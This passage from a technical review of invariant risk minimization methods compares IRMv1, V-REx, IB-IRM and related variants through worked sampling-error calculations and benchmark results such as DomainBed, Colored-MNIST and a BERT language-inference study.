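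Zhou and colleagues also checked whether the learned features still contained the color by training a second network to predict the color from them. That network was right 89.2% of the time with IRMv1's features and 50.0% with sparse IRM's, which is no better than guessing. On a dataset of objects pasted onto colored backgrounds, sparse IRM reached 87.4% accuracy with a much larger network, compared with 72.5% for IRMv1 and 78.1% for BIRM. The researchers did not vary the number of training images in that experiment.

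### A comparison by calibration

An *information bottleneck* is a softer restriction on the model. IB-IRM adds the term γ·Var(φ) to the IRMv1 objective, which penalizes variance in the model's output. Too strong a bottleneck leads back to the zero predictor. In the two-bit model with α = 0.25, the invariant predictor 0.5·X₁ has an output variance of 0.25, and its loss is 0.125 lower than the zero predictor's. The zero predictor therefore has the lower objective once γ exceeds 0.5.

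Yoshida and Naganuma (2024), in *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration*, compared IB-IRM with ERM and four other IRM methods. A classifier is *calibrated* if, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure divides the predictions into bins by confidence:

ECE = Σ (share of examples in the bin)·|accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|.

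If a predictor is invariant, the average outcome for a given output is the same in every environment, so any overconfidence should be the same too. Yoshida and Naganuma therefore measured non-invariance by the variance of the expected calibration error (ECE) across environments. They chose when to stop training so that the methods would have similar test accuracies, which averaged between 75.0% and 78.1%.

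| Variance of ECE | ERM | IRMv1 | IB-IRM | BIRM | IRM Game | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 2.2 | 3.6 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 4.4 | 11.2 |
| PACS (photos, art, cartoons, sketches) | 19.9 | 23.6 | 22.1 | 45.8 | 16.7 | 6.2 |
| VLCS (four photo collections) | 18.0 | 66.0 | 5.8 | 12.8 | 6.5 | 33.5 |
| Average | 13.4 | 31.1 | 9.4 | 20.2 | 9.2 | 17.0 |

IRM Game gives each environment its own final predictor and averages these predictors, and PAIR balances the loss against the IRMv1 and REx penalties. Yoshida and Naganuma single out IB-IRM as the most consistent method. IB-IRM's average is lower than ERM's and much lower than IRMv1's, but slightly higher than IRM Game's. The rankings also change between datasets, and the spread over three runs was large (ERM's figure on PACS, for example, was 19.9 ± 17.4).

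The ECE is imperfect evidence of invariance because two environments can have the same total ECE with errors in different bins, and the zero predictor is perfectly calibrated wherever the two classes are balanced. The ECE is also biased upward in small samples. In a bin where the confidence and the true accuracy are both 75%, the measured accuracy is off by about 3.5 percentage points on average with 100 examples and 1.1 with 1,000. Environments of different sizes can therefore appear to differ in calibration when they don't. The main comparison did not vary the sample size, so it cannot show which method is most stable with little data.

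### Risk extrapolation and the variance of a few losses

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, train on artificial environments made by combining the real ones with weights that may be negative. Because an average loss is linear in the data distribution, the loss on an artificial environment is the same weighted combination of the losses on the real ones, so it can be computed without new images.

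In the two-bit model, weights of −1 on the environment with β = 0.1 and 2 on the one with β = 0.2 give exactly the environment with β = 0.3. Weights of −7 and 8 give β = 0.9, the test environment in which the color reverses. But extrapolation magnifies sampling error. If the two measured losses have equal and independent errors, the standard error of the combination is √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.2 times that of a single loss at β = 0.3 and √(7² + 8²) ≈ 10.6 times at β = 0.9. If the digit's observed disagreement rates are 0.245 and 0.255 instead of 0.25, the extrapolated rate at β = 0.9 is 0.325.

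The more common version of the method, V-REx, uses a smoother objective:

V-REx: minimize over f: Σₑ Lₑ(f) + λ·Var(Lₑ(f)),

where the variance is taken across the training environments. Sampling error inflates this variance, just as it inflates IRMv1's squared slopes. For the true invariant predictor 0.5·X₁ at α = 0.25, the measured loss is 0.125 plus the observed disagreement rate, so with m environments of n examples the average penalty is (1 − 1/m)·0.1875/n. The zero predictor pays no penalty, and on average it has the lower objective once λ exceeds 8n/3 with two environments or 3n with three. The corresponding threshold for IRMv1 was 2n/3.

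With V-REx, the zero predictor overtakes 0.5·X₁ at λ ≈ 22,000 in the three shifted environments of the worked example, compared with 7,300 for IRMv1. V-REx can therefore use a larger λ here, and near the invariant predictor it penalizes a small dependence on the color about three quarters as strongly as IRMv1 does. It still fails at infinite λ, because the only odd predictor besides zero with equal losses in all three environments has a loss of 2.44, compared with 0.5 for zero.

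With few environments, the variance is also a very imprecise estimate. If the m environments are equally sized and the errors are roughly normal, the part due to sampling noise has a relative standard deviation of √(2/(m − 1)), which is 141% for two environments, 100% for three and 50% for nine. The same penalty weight can therefore be mild in one pair of samples and severe in another. More examples reduce the average size of the noise but not its relative standard deviation.

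More examples also cannot make up for an unlucky choice of environments. Suppose the strength of a spurious feature is normally distributed across environments. In one out of ten pairs of environments, the measured variance of that strength will be less than 1.6% of its true value, even with unlimited examples from both. V-REx would then barely penalize the feature.

Lin and colleagues included V-REx as a baseline in their sample-size experiments. On Colored-MNIST, it held up slightly better than IRMv1 as the sample shrank, but its accuracy still fell from 69.1% to 32.6%. In their linear regression, its error was larger than IRMv1's at every sample size and rose from 5.55 with 5,000 examples to 15.12 with 500. These results do not support penalizing the variance of the losses as a general remedy for small samples.

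### Environments with different amounts of noise

V-REx requires equal losses, which invariance does not. Jin, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label*, consider environments where the inputs themselves are noisy to different degrees, as when snow hides part of a dog in one set of photographs and water blurs it in another. Their method, ICorr, minimizes

Σₑ Lₑ(f) + λ·Var(Covₑ(f(X), Y)).

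Noise that is independent of the outcome does not change the covariance between the prediction and the outcome, so it does not contribute to this penalty.

In the two-bit example, α is 0.1 and β is 0.2 in one environment and 0.25 in the other. Both inputs have normally distributed noise, with mean 0.2 and variance 0.01 in the first environment and mean 0.1 and variance 0.02 in the second. For a predictor w·X₁, the scalar IRM constraint becomes 1.05w² = 0.8w in the first environment and 1.03w² = 0.8w in the second. The non-zero solutions are 0.762 and 0.777, so no non-zero w satisfies both. The IRMv1 solution collapses to zero once λ exceeds about 41 million, and the V-REx solution also ends at zero. ICorr's covariance is 0.8w in both environments, and its solution has a loss of 0.1805 when tested without the noise, the same as the intended predictor.

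Jin and colleagues calculated this failure on exact distributions, so more data would not remove it, even though it resembles the failure caused by sampling error. ICorr does not solve the sampling problem either. When the outcomes are balanced, its condition is the same as that of MRI-v1, Huh and Baidya's method, and only the zero predictor satisfies that condition at the shifted rates of the worked example. The goal of ICorr also differs from invariance as defined earlier. If one hospital's instrument is noisier than another's, the same reading is weaker evidence at the first hospital, so E[Y | X₁] differs between the two.

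On Colored-MNIST, Jin and colleagues left one training environment clean and added noise of variance 0.5 to the other. Over 100 runs, average accuracy in a clean test environment was 53.7% for ICorr, 43.2% for V-REx, 36.9% for IRMv1 and 35.4% for ERM. ICorr's accuracy ranged from 26.7% to 69.4% across runs, so its best result overstates its reliability. Without added noise, ICorr scored 68.3%, about the same as V-REx (69.0%) and IRMv1 (67.5%). The experiments varied the noise but kept the number of examples fixed.

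### Extrapolating the IRMv1 penalty

In May 2025, Yoshida and Slavakis applied the idea of risk extrapolation to IRMv1's penalty. The squared slope of an average is not linear in the data distribution, so they first replaced it with the average squared slope of single examples:

Jₑ(φ) = Eₑ[((d/dw) ℓ(w·φ(X), Y) at w = 1)²],

where ℓ is the loss on one example. Their first method, mm-IRMv1, penalizes the largest extrapolated combination of the Jₑ. With two environments and a minimum weight of −1, this is twice the larger Jₑ minus the smaller one. Their second, v-IRMv1, penalizes the sum of the Jₑ plus γ times their variance.

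Jₑ is IRMv1's penalty computed with batches of a single example. It is never smaller than the squared slope it replaces, so a small Jₑ guarantees a small IRMv1 penalty, but the converse fails. Under the square loss at α = 0.25, the invariant predictor 0.5·X₁ has a Jₑ of 0.1875 however much data there is, while the zero predictor has a Jₑ of 0. With two environments, the zero predictor has the lower objective once λ exceeds about 0.67 for v-IRMv1 or 1.33 for mm-IRMv1. In effect, the new penalty keeps a bias that would otherwise shrink as 1/n.

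The methods nevertheless did better than IRMv1 in the published tests. The first test was a linear regression with five stable inputs, five spurious ones and 1,000 examples in each of two environments. A parameter e sets the spread of the stable inputs and the noise in the spurious ones. The table gives the average squared error of the estimated coefficients on the stable inputs, whose true values are all 1.

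| Values of e | IRMv1 | v-IRMv1 | mm-IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 2 | 0.487 | 0.414 | 0.218 |
| 0.2 and 1 | 0.798 | 0.503 | 0.222 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 1.418 | 1.151 | 1.006 |

All three methods got worse as the environments became more alike. Setting the five coefficients to zero would give an error of 1, so in the last row even mm-IRMv1 did no better than a predictor that ignores the stable inputs. Each figure is an average of three runs, and in the first row the standard deviations were larger than the averages.

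On Colored-MNIST with a large network, v-IRMv1 reached 68.1% and mm-IRMv1 66.8%, against 64.7% for IRMv1. Yoshida and Slavakis chose these models using data from the test environment. Across four image datasets, v-IRMv1 raised the average from 68.2% to 69.3%, while mm-IRMv1 lowered it to 68.0%. Yoshida and Slavakis attribute the weaker result of mm-IRMv1 to its maximum, which can switch abruptly from one environment to another during training.

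During the last 50 passes through the Colored-MNIST data, IRMv1's penalty approached zero, while the new methods' penalties stayed higher. This fits the explanation suggested above for small batches, that squaring the slopes of individual examples makes memorization harder. The experiments varied the number of environments, their similarity and the size of the network, but not the number of examples, so they do not show that extrapolation makes IRMv1 more stable in small samples. The calculation for V-REx gives a reason to expect extrapolation to make it less stable when the weights are large.

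### Invariance across prompts

A more recent proposal looks for invariance when a trained model is used, rather than during training. In the essay *Against All Likelihood* (December 2026), Lopez-Paz, one of the inventors of IRM, argues that invariance across contexts, rather than probability, indicates whether a statement is true. He suggests asking a language model the same question from several perspectives, such as those of different medical specialists, and then prompting it to extract what the answers have in common.

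The essay reports no experiments. It mentions sampling error once, when it notes that IRM is trained on only some of the possible environments and finitely many examples from each. Lopez-Paz says there is limited evidence that IRM improves on ERM, and attributes this partly to labels carrying only a few bits of information per example. Longer answers that include the model's reasoning might reveal more about which features it used.

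The proposal can also suffer from too few environments. Lopez-Paz points out that different prompts to one model are not independent sources, so they cannot expose an error that runs through all its training data. A model that has learned a false claim may repeat it from every perspective it is asked to take. He suggests using other models, retrieved documents or experiments as additional environments.

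## What benchmark comparisons show

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared IRM and seven other methods with ERM on seven image datasets, and none clearly outperformed ERM. This result fits Lopez-Paz's remark, six years later, that there is limited evidence for IRM.

### DomainBed

Earlier papers had each used their own networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings, so a better score could come from any of these instead of the method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a shared testbed, *DomainBed*, to remove these differences. For each dataset, it leaves out each environment in turn, trains on the rest and tests on the one left out. It tries each method with 20 random combinations of settings per left-out environment. They ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

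They compared three rules for choosing among the 20 combinations:

- *Training-domain validation* picks the one with the highest accuracy on held-out examples from the training environments.
- *Leave-one-domain-out validation* leaves out each training environment in turn, trains on the others and picks the one with the highest average accuracy on the environments left out.
- *Oracle selection* uses held-out examples from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz included it for comparison but do not consider it a valid way to evaluate a method.

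The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Training-domain: ERM / IRM | Leave-one-out: ERM / IRM | Oracle: ERM / IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored-MNIST | 52.0 / 51.8 | 34.2 / 36.3 | 58.5 / 70.2 |
| Rotated digits | 98.0 / 97.9 | 98.0 / 97.7 | 98.1 / 97.9 |
| VLCS | 77.4 / 78.1 | 76.8 / 77.2 | 77.8 / 77.1 |
| PACS | 85.7 / 84.4 | 83.3 / 82.9 | 87.1 / 84.6 |
| Office-Home | 67.5 / 66.6 | 67.3 / 66.7 | 67.1 / 67.2 |
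| Terra Incognita (camera traps) | 47.2 / 47.9 | 46.2 / 44.0 | 52.7 / 50.9 |
| DomainNet | 41.2 / 35.7 | 40.8 / 35.3 | 41.6 / 36.0 |
| Average | 67.0 / 66.0 | 63.8 / 62.9 | 68.9 / 69.2 |

The published version, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), extended the comparison to 14 methods and 58,000 models. No method beat ERM's average by more than one point, and no improvement was statistically significant. Ties with ERM are partly to be expected, because most of the methods become ERM when their penalty weight is zero.

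The gap between IRM and ERM varies widely across datasets. With training-domain validation, IRM's average is one point lower than ERM's, almost entirely because of DomainNet. With oracle selection, IRM's average is slightly higher, but only because of Colored-MNIST. Over the other six datasets, it is 1.8 points lower.

IRM could fail to win on those six datasets even without sampling error. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that the datasets' environments change the images but probably not the true relation between image and label. Under this kind of change, called covariate shift, IRM has no advantage over ERM even with unlimited data. A network may still rely on the background of a camera-trap photograph because it has not learned the animal's shape well enough. But the background adds little information about the label once the shape is known, so this is not the kind of reliance IRM was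 designed to correct.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers often reuse the DomainBed results. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) lists PACS accuracies of 85.5% for ERM and 83.5% for IRM, and its ERM figures match those in the 2021 version of DomainBed in every environment. ERM trails IRM by 0.1 points on art but leads by 4.4 on cartoons, 0.5 on photographs and 3.2 on sketches. If these four styles were a random sample, the average lead of 2.0 points would have a standard error of about 1.1, so the difference could be due to chance.

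*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports that later studies found ERM similarly hard to beat on WILDS, a collection of datasets with real changes between environments. Much of the newer work fine-tunes large pretrained models such as CLIP. *Preserving Domain Generalization in Fine-Tuning via Joint Parameter Selection* (2025) takes this approach and still describes ERM as a strong baseline.

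The largest recent comparison covers models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on 95 tasks, mostly starting from pretrained components, and chose settings by training-domain validation. They did not test IRM, and the closest method they tested was JAT, which trains features so that a second network cannot predict which environment an example came from. The table gives accuracy for JAT and for the two methods with the highest scores on these tasks.

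| Task | ERM | JAT | MBCD | MOOSA | Trained on the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions (video and audio) | 59.8 | 63.0 | 64.9 | 63.8 | 71.1 |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoons (video and audio) | 68.9 | 69.8 | 70.2 | 71.0 | 92.8 |
| Motor faults | 69.9 | 70.9 | 69.1 | 78.2 | 99.9 |
| Sentiment | 65.6 | 66.1 | 62.3 | 66.6 | 75.2 |

Dong and colleagues call the gains over ERM marginal, although MOOSA's lead on motor faults is more than eight points. The rankings vary by task, with MBCD best on kitchen actions and worst on motor faults. JAT slightly outperforms ERM on all four tasks, but it makes the features themselves similar across environments, which is a different condition from IRM's.

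IRMv1 does better when researchers plant the misleading cue themselves, as Grunenwald and colleagues did in their 2026 text experiments.

### Choosing the penalty weight without the test environment

On Colored-MNIST, the model selection rule affects accuracy more than the method does. IRM's accuracy is 70.2% with oracle selection, 51.8% with training-domain validation and 36.3% with leave-one-domain-out validation.

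Training-domain validation fails here when the environment with reversed colors is hidden. A predictor that follows the color is then right on 85% of the training data, compared with 75% for one that follows the digit. Validation accuracy therefore favors the color, and a larger validation set makes this choice more certain, so sampling error is not the cause. When either of the other two environments is hidden, the training data includes the reversed one, so color is nearly useless and even ERM can approach 75%. Averaging 75% for each of these two cases with 10% for the reversed environment gives 53%, close to what both methods scored.

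Leave-one-domain-out validation correctly measures performance in a new environment, but its effective sample size is the number of environments. With two training environments, each validation model trains on only one. The best predictor from all the inputs has zero slope in that environment, so with enough data λ makes no difference to the solution. The validation score then gives no information about whether a given λ would stop a model trained on both environments from using color.

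The training objective is no better a guide. Kamath and colleagues trained networks on Colored-MNIST 100 times, with settings drawn at random from the ranges Arjovsky and colleagues had used and λ between 100 and 1,000,000. Under the square loss, IRMv1 had a much lower test loss than ERM overall. But the network with the lowest IRMv1 objective on the training environments, computed with λ = 1,000,000 for every run, had a notably higher test loss than the zero predictor.

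The two-bit calculation suggests why. With 25,000 images per environment, sampling noise gives the true invariant predictor an average penalty of 1,000,000 × 0.1875/25,000 = 7.5 per environment, on top of its loss of 0.375. The zero predictor's total is 0.5, and a network that has memorized its training labels can have a total near zero, so the criterion ranks the invariant predictor below both. The selected network did worse than the zero predictor at test time, so it had probably memorized some of its training data or used color in a way whose measured slopes happened to be small.

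Computing the objective on held-out images from the training environments would reveal memorization, and a smaller λ would reduce the noise. At λ = 1,000, the ERM predictor's average total in the two-bit model is about 2.0 per environment. The invariant predictor's is about 0.41 with 5,000 held-out images per environment, so choosing the predictor with the lowest total would usually give the correct result. With 1,000 held-out images, the invariant predictor's average rises to 0.56, and the zero predictor has the lowest average total. Choosing λ this way also requires a second λ for the comparison, which the training data can't determine.

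### Label noise and memorization

Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, asked when invariance methods should beat ERM in finite samples. They analysed a linear classifier with many more inputs than training examples. A few inputs are invariant features that determine the true label. A few others are spurious and agree with the true label in a fraction γ of the training examples. The rest are random numbers, which the classifier can use to memorize individual examples. They then flipped a fraction η of the labels at random.

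Compare a classifier that relies on the invariant features with one that relies on the spurious features, when both memorize whatever they would otherwise get wrong. With n examples, the first must memorize the ηn flipped labels. The second must memorize every example whose given label disagrees with the spurious features, which is [γη + (1 − γ)(1 − η)]·n examples. The difference is

n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η).

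Each memorized example adds an average amount C to the squared size of the coefficients, and gradient descent tends toward the smallest coefficients that fit the data. Qiao and Low prove that the spurious classifier is the smaller of the two, with high probability, if

‖w_inv‖² − ‖w_spu‖² ≥ C·n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η),

where w_inv and w_spu are the coefficients that the two classifiers put on the invariant and spurious features.

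For γ = 0.99 and 1,000 examples without label noise, the spurious classifier has to memorize 10 examples and the invariant classifier none. With 25% label noise, they have to memorize 255 and 250, so the invariant classifier's advantage falls from 10 examples to 5. With 10,000 examples and the same noise, its advantage is 50. In simulations with γ = 0.99, ERM classified the minority group (examples where the spurious features are misleading) almost perfectly without label noise. Its error on this group rose as Qiao and Low added noise and fell when they added data.

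IRMv1 can resist memorization because its penalty changes the direction of the training update. For one example with label 1 and score φ, Qiao and Low show that the IRMv1 gradient is the ERM gradient multiplied by

1 + 2λφ·[σ − 1 + φσ(1 − σ)], where σ = 1/(1 + exp(−φ)).

At λ = 100, this factor is negative for scores between about 0.01 and 1.26, so training lowers scores in that range. This hinders memorizing a flipped label, which requires raising the score above about 1.26. The formula is exact only for batches of one example. In larger batches, slopes can cancel, which makes the resistance to memorization weaker.

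On Colored-MNIST, ERM was competitive with IRM and V-REx when there was almost no label noise. As the noise increased to 25%, IRM and V-REx clearly outperformed it and memorized fewer of the flipped labels. They still avoided severe memorization when training lasted four times as long.

This advantage did not carry over to real images. The table shows accuracy with 10% label noise, for the worst-classified group in the first four rows and averaged over test environments in the others.

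| Dataset | ERM | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds+ | 64.6 | 63.3 | 66.6 |
| Waterbirds | 61.4 | 58.8 | 59.2 |
| CelebA+ | 65.4 | 62.4 | 69.9 |
| CelebA | 63.1 | 59.3 | 60.2 |
| PACS | 82.0 | 80.4 | 81.4 |
| VLCS | 75.0 | 74.6 | 75.0 |
| Office-Home | 62.2 | 61.2 | 60.6 |
| Terra Incognita | 52.1 | 48.3 | 48.3 |

IRM scores below ERM on all eight datasets, even though Qiao and Low chose the settings using validation data from the test distribution. One reason they suggest is that pretrained networks need fewer training steps, so they memorize less noise under any method. Another is that the spurious feature may be no easier to learn than the right one. For example, in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognize blond hair and the spurious feature is gender, which could be harder to recognize than hair color.

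The third reason is that the environments may be too similar. Waterbirds+ and CelebA+ each have two environments, and the reliability of the spurious feature differs between them by less than 2 percentage points, compared with 10 in Colored-MNIST. Sampling error matters most here. In the two-bit model, solving the exact constraint equally well with a gap one fifth as large takes 25 times as many examples, about 1.5 million per environment instead of 60,000. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images in total. A direct test can detect the difference with fewer examples, but it still needs about 1,500 per environment if the background is misleading in 3% of one and 5% of the other. Sampling error is a weaker explanation for CelebA+, which has many more images.

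### A language task with more and less data

Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*, varied the amount of data. Their task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They gave each example an artificial marker that matched the correct label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, then fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on about 549,000 examples.

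| Marker matches the label | ERM | IRMv1 | Trained without markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 93.5 | 92.3 | 90.0 |
| 33% of the time | 85.2 | 87.2 | 89.3 |
| Never | 79.2 | 83.5 | 88.9 |

When the marker is always wrong, IRMv1 closes a little under half of the gap between ERM and a model trained without the markers. But in a small artificial version of the task, IRMv1 did not use the marker at all and reached 100% test accuracy, while ERM got 0%.

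Dranker and colleagues then varied the number of examples (from 25,000 to 500,000), the strength of the cue and the share of examples that contained it. IRMv1 tended to beat ERM only when all three were high. When any of them was low, IRMv1 was less stable and ERM did better. The effects of data size and prevalence are what we would expect from sampling error. If only a tenth of the examples contain the cue, only that tenth provides evidence that its reliability varies. The experiment on strength kept the two environments 20 points apart, so it tested the effect of how well the cue predicted the label rather than how much its reliability differed between environments.

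Sampling error cannot explain why IRMv1 kept using the marker with the full dataset. With about 275,000 examples per environment, the standard error of the difference in the marker's reliability is roughly 0.1 percentage points, while the true difference is 20 points. Memorization or incomplete optimization is a more likely cause. IRMv1's results varied widely between random seeds, which suggests incomplete optimization.

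### Different causes of the same score

If IRM does no better than ERM on a benchmark, we cannot tell why from the score alone. At least four causes can produce the same result, and testing for each one requires a different experiment.

| Possible cause | Experiment that would help identify it |
|---|---|
| Sampling error | Add examples from the same environments, keeping the model and training procedure fixed |
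| Environments too similar | Use more varied environments with the same total number of examples |
| No useful invariant predictor | Remove the spurious cue from the training data and test in new environments |
| Optimization failure | Start training at a known invariant predictor and see whether the objective ends up lower |

DomainBed does not include the first experiment, and it avoids small samples by design. Earlier work on rotated digits used the same 1,000 images in every environment, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz divided the full collection among the environments because they considered an artificial shortage of data unrealistic. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how quickly IRM deteriorates as data become scarce.

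They also ask whether a useful invariant predictor exists in these datasets at all, since it is unclear why a network trained only on photographs should recognize cartoons. Dong and colleagues trained models on the test environment, but those models can use relations that hold only there, so they don't show whether an invariant predictor exists. The model that Dranker and colleagues trained without markers is a better reference, because its accuracy of about 89% shows that BERT can solve the task without the cue.

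Optimization can also hide a failure that theory predicts. Kamath and colleagues trained networks using the label noise and color rates at which scalar IRM should do worse than ERM, but the test loss was about the same under both methods. With the same number of examples, IRMv1's disadvantage became clearer when they gave the network separate branches for the digit and the color, especially in a version of the task where color was the stable feature.
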